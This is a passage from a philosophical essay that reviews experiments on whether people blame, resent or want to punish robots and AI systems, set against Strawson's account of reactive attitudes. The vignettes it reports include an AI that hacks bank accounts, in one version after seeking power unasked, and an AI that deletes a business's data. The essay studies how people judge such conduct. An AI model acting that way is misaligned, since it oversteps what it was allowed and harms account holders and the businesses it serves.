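Strawson's approach starts from how people respond to one another, so his followers have reason to ask how people respond to machines. In an early study, *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues introduced 40 undergraduates, one at a time, to a real humanoid robot called Robovie. For about fifteen minutes Robovie chatted with the student, gave a short lesson on bonsai trees and ran a scavenger hunt with a $20 prize. It then scored the hunt wrongly and denied the student the prize. In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. The students thought a person who did the same would be more accountable than Robovie, and a vending machine less so.

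A student who lost the prize might think only that Robovie's error caused her loss. She might also blame the robot, which means judging that it did something wrong and that this counts against it. Or she might resent it, taking the false score as a sign that it had too little regard for her. People often have one of these responses without the others. Frost causes burst pipes, but nobody blames it. Someone who reads about a fraud in another country can blame the banker responsible without feeling much about him. Strawson's account is mainly about resentment and similar attitudes, while most experiments on machines have measured judgments about causes and blame.

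Robovie was also less independent than it seemed. As Time pointed out, human operators controlled it from another room. The students' answers are still evidence of how people treat a robot that appears to act by itself.

### Calling a machine the cause

For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) recruited participants online in Britain and the United States. The participants read short stories about a bank hacking and rated each party from 0 to 100, separately for cause and blame. In the first of five studies, 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI at 80 as a cause and the user at 42. For blame, the averages were 78 and 45, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually consider medium-sized.

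In later studies, Carro and Lagnado varied who decided on the hacking, and also swapped the roles of human and machine. These were the average ratings:

| What happened | AI as cause | Human as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders AI to hack | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI seeks power and decides to hack | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |
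| AI orders human to hack | 56 | 84 | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 27 | 93 | 26 | 94 |

When the AI only followed orders, its rating for blame was about fifteen points lower than its rating as a cause, whereas the human's was slightly higher. Participants apparently thought the AI had done a lot to bring about the losses, but held this against it less than they would against a person. A human who hacked on an AI's orders got 87 for blame, compared with 47 for an AI that hacked on a human's orders. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants blamed the human more because people see a human as freer to depart from instructions.

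More independence did not always lead to more blame. Participants blamed an AI that chose its own goal about as much as one that chose only the means, although the first had started seeking power without being asked. They seem to have cared about who decided to hack the accounts rather than how autonomous the system was in general. The paper gives slightly inconsistent participant numbers for this comparison, but that can't explain the larger differences in the table. A more serious limitation is that every story was about the same kind of crime.

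### Blaming a machine that knew

How much we blame a person usually depends heavily on what they knew. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether the same is true of machines and companies. Each of 513 Americans read one version of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis knew about the pollution in only some versions. The outcome also varied, so that either many people became ill or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did.

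Participants rated wrongness and blame from 1 to 7. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in blame, after excluding variation due to the other factors. The type of agent (human, company or robot) accounted for only about 4 per cent and did not significantly affect the wrongness ratings. Participants therefore reduced their blame for an ignorant robot much as they did for an ignorant employee, which looks like an excuse in Strawson's sense rather than an exemption.

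Perhaps the participants meant only that the robot "knew" about the pollution in the way that a phone knows the time. Stuart and Kneer tested this by asking how far people agreed with several wordings shown on the same screen, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information". People did not prefer the cautious wordings more for the robot than for the employee. This is only weak evidence that they meant "knew" literally, because someone who thought that the robot knew only in a loose sense could agree with every wording.

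When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. If the robot knew about the pollution, they also blamed it less when people fell ill than when nobody did, although people usually blame human beings more for worse outcomes. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that after a real disaster people want to find the human being who is responsible. The result needs repeating, since the difference between the two outcomes was only just statistically significant. If it holds up, it suggests that people blame machines most freely when the stakes are low.

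Other experiments disagree on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. According to Carro and Lagnado's summary of earlier work, Bertram Malle and his colleagues found that people blamed robots more than humans for declining to sacrifice one person to save several. A healthcare study found roughly equal blame. In an experiment with 347 people, Kneer and Stuart (2021, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*) found that blame depended on how far participants thought an AI system could be reckless. The more sophisticated the system, the more blame participants shifted to it from its user.

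Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) reviewed 36 studies in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* and concluded that people see machines as having an "incomplete" or "partial" form of moral agency. The machine's appearance and behaviour, the age of the person judging, the culture and the setting all affect these judgements. But researchers have only recently developed a direct measure of perceived moral agency, so the review also relies on indirect signs such as blame. Partial blame might mean that people see a machine as partly a moral agent, that some people see it as a moral agent and others don't, or that people choose a middling score because they find the machine hard to classify.

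### Where the blame goes

Carro and Lagnado's fourth study bears on Véliz's worry about humans escaping blame. It added a developer who had either ignored the results of safety tests or not carried them out. This hardly changed the AI's ratings but lowered the user's, especially when the user had only asked for money. In that version, participants rated the developer at about 82 as a cause and the AI at 73, though the difference was not statistically significant. The developer did not escape blame just because the AI had decided to hack the accounts. However, the story made the developer's negligence obvious, and in real cases people may not know about it.

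Courts have a further problem, because under current American law an AI system cannot be at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the blame people would otherwise give the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four cases of accidental harm. In one case, criminals cloned a voice to fake a kidnapping, and in another, an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors learned a simplified legal test of fault, based on carelessness, causation and whether someone could have foreseen the harm. They then divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and its deployer (the company that put the system into service).

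Of the 190 jurors who passed the checks, 36.3 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person, and asked them to divide the fault again without it. For example, three jurors who judged a case about a leaked manuscript had each given 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, which then had 55 per cent. Another scaled up the other three shares in proportion, to 12, 47 and 41 per cent. The third gave 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the deployer and 45 to the user, so the deployer had less fault than before.

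Nguyen and colleagues call this movement of fault to the victim or user "blame leakage", and they measure it in two ways. The simpler way assumes that the deployer should take on all the AI's fault. If juror *j* gave the AI a share *a*, any increase in the combined shares of the victim and user counts as leakage, apart from a small allowance for rounding. By this measure there was leakage in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, or 73 per cent. The other measure allows for scaling up. A party with an original share *s* would be expected to get

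100*s* / (100 − *a*)

so the victim in the manuscript case, with *s* = 10 and *a* = 15, would get about 11.8 per cent. Only fault beyond this counts as leakage, which happened in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27 per cent.

The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame to victims and users, because the higher one includes jurors who kept everyone's relative shares the same. Both figures matter to victims, since a larger share of the fault can reduce their compensation. But neither measures resentment, because the jurors were applying a legal test, and a juror can find a cyclist 20 per cent at fault for a crash without being angry with her.

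### Wanting to punish a machine

A wish to punish seems closer to resentment. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima and colleagues described harm in medicine or war to 3,315 Americans. The agent was an AI program, a robot or a human, working either under supervision or alone. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' desire to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. They rated the machines' awareness of what they had done at only 0.54, compared with 1.92 for the humans. A smaller study of 244 people, chosen to be demographically representative, supported these findings.

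Most participants thought a machine could learn from its mistakes, but doubted that punishing it would deter it or give it what it deserved. Those who thought machines could learn were no more likely than others to want to punish them, which is some evidence against the idea that by "punish" participants meant something like "retrain". Those who thought punishment would deter machines, or be fitting retribution, wanted to punish them somewhat more.

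The philosopher John Danaher had predicted this kind of conflict, which he called a retribution gap. He thought people harmed by robots would want a culpable wrongdoer to punish, but that there might be nobody who deserved punishment. Lima and colleagues think their results support him. They also describe participants' responses as reactive attitudes, but this goes beyond what they measured. As Strawson noted, people can punish without much feeling, and a participant may tick "punish" because the story describes a crime and crimes normally have penalties.

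People's willingness to punish a machine can also differ from their willingness to blame it. *People may punish not blame robots* (2021) describes experiments with a robot that admitted to doing wrong. People who watched it online seemed more willing to punish it than to blame it, and its apparent lack of emotion had more to do with this than its apparent agency did. In a further laboratory study, people were unwilling to do either, so answers to online questions may not predict how people would behave with a robot in the room.

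### Evidence of resentment

Robovie was in the room with the students, and some of them reacted with what sounds like resentment. According to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), some accused it of lying or cheating. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues' *Coding Manual for the Study* (2013) classifies objections and accusations separately. A student who tells the robot that it has miscounted is correcting an error, but one who says it is cheating seems to think that it treated her unfairly on purpose. Strawson thought people resent this kind of attitude.

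But people also accuse vending machines of stealing their money. To find out whether the students resented Robovie, researchers could adapt the test for Nour's anger about the frosting. They could give some students the $20 without comment, and others an apology from the robot but no money. If only the money helped, the students were probably just annoyed at losing it. If the apology helped, but helped less when students learned that the robot would print the same words to anybody, that would be evidence that they had wanted Robovie itself to recognise what it had done.

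Researchers have also studied what kind of mind people think a machine has. People who see no attitudes in a machine have little to resent. Participants in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things. They thought the AIs had a low to moderate capacity for thought and planning and very little capacity to feel, but rated the AIs' moral agency higher than these mental capacities. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between how much fault jurors gave the AI and how much they thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel, with correlations of about 0.1.

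Despite an apparent conflict, these results are compatible with Stuart and Kneer's finding that blame depends heavily on what the machine knew, because someone can think that a robot knew the fertiliser was harmful and that it feels nothing. People may blame a machine on the basis of a few facts about the case, such as what information it had and whether it made the decision, without thinking that it could care about them. This would explain why there is so much evidence that people blame machines and so little that they resent them.

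In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) investigated how people react when they do think a machine can feel. In four experiments with 2,702 Americans, they described an imaginary assistant called Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The autonomous version could change its own goals, and the sentient version enjoyed a cool breeze. Across all their measures, sentience had a larger average effect (0.90 standard deviations) than autonomy (0.70). Describing Corion as sentient made people more likely to see it as having a mind and to think that AIs in general deserve moral consideration. Describing it as autonomous made AI seem slightly more threatening.

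In Pauketat and colleagues' story, Corion's boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime, but the researchers measured views on how AIs should be treated and whether they were dangerous, not blame. The results are mainly about AIs as moral patients. They do suggest that autonomy alone may lead people to treat a machine as a hazard, which belongs to Strawson's objective attitude. Participants also saw a sentient Corion as more autonomous, even when the story did not describe it as autonomous. If developers make assistants that seem to have feelings, users may come to see them as governing themselves too, which could make resentment more common.

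### What the experiments can settle

Experiments of this kind can test claims about what people are disposed to do. The students who blamed Robovie are evidence against the claim that nobody could seriously blame a machine, and the lower ratings for machines in Carro and Lagnado's role-swapping study are evidence against the claim that people already treat AI systems as they treat each other. Better experiments could establish whether resentment towards machines is common, and whether it lasts once people know how the machine works.

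It is much less clear that experiments could establish whether these responses are fitting. If 65 per cent of students hold Robovie accountable and 35 per cent don't, those figures don't show which group is right. The experiments bear on Smith and Vickers's condition that the community is disposed to respond to a machine with reactive attitudes, but not on their condition that the machine has the capacities those attitudes assume. The students might have blamed Robovie just as sincerely whether a program or a person in the next room had chosen its words, even though only the person could have been lying to them.

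Prejudice is another reason not to infer what is fitting from what people do. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, argue that blame often follows differences in power and social expectations, and that robots can reinforce this. They cite research in which men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands but did not like female robots that did the same. Since the commands were equally questionable, if the men resented the female robots more for refusing, this would be evidence of the men's prejudice, not of the robots' responsibility.

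Someone who holds the practice-first view would object to drawing the line here, because if taking part is what makes something a moral agent, there is no further fact about the machine that the experiments could leave out. Stuart and Kneer suggest, more mildly, that blame is fundamentally social and that public opinion often decides who is blameworthy. They add that if people widely blamed machines, this would eventually have moral and legal significance even if it were a mistake. This is probably true of the law, which could make AI systems liable as it has companies. But calling the blame a mistake assumes that the public can be wrong about who is blameworthy.

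A more careful practice-first theorist would look beyond the majority response in a survey, because a practice includes ways of challenging and withdrawing first reactions. Anna may drop her complaint when she learns that somebody pushed Ben, and her considered response is better evidence of what the practice requires than her first one. The theorist could therefore ask whether people's blame for machines survives this sort of correction. Lima's participants wanted to punish AI systems but mostly did not think the punishment would be fitting retribution, so part of their response seems to conflict with their own standards. *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of psychological experiments, also reports that ordinary judgements closely fit the view that AI systems can be moral agents but that the blame goes to the humans causally accountable for what those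 systems do.

This version of the practice-first view makes experiments more relevant to what is fitting, but it calls for different experiments. Researchers would need to follow people who had worked with the same assistant for months, tell them how it produced its promises and apologies, and see whether they still complained to it and accepted its answers. Even then, the theorist would have to explain why learning how the assistant works should change anyone's mind. The obvious explanation is that people had assumed it could understand them, but the practice doesn't determine whether it can.
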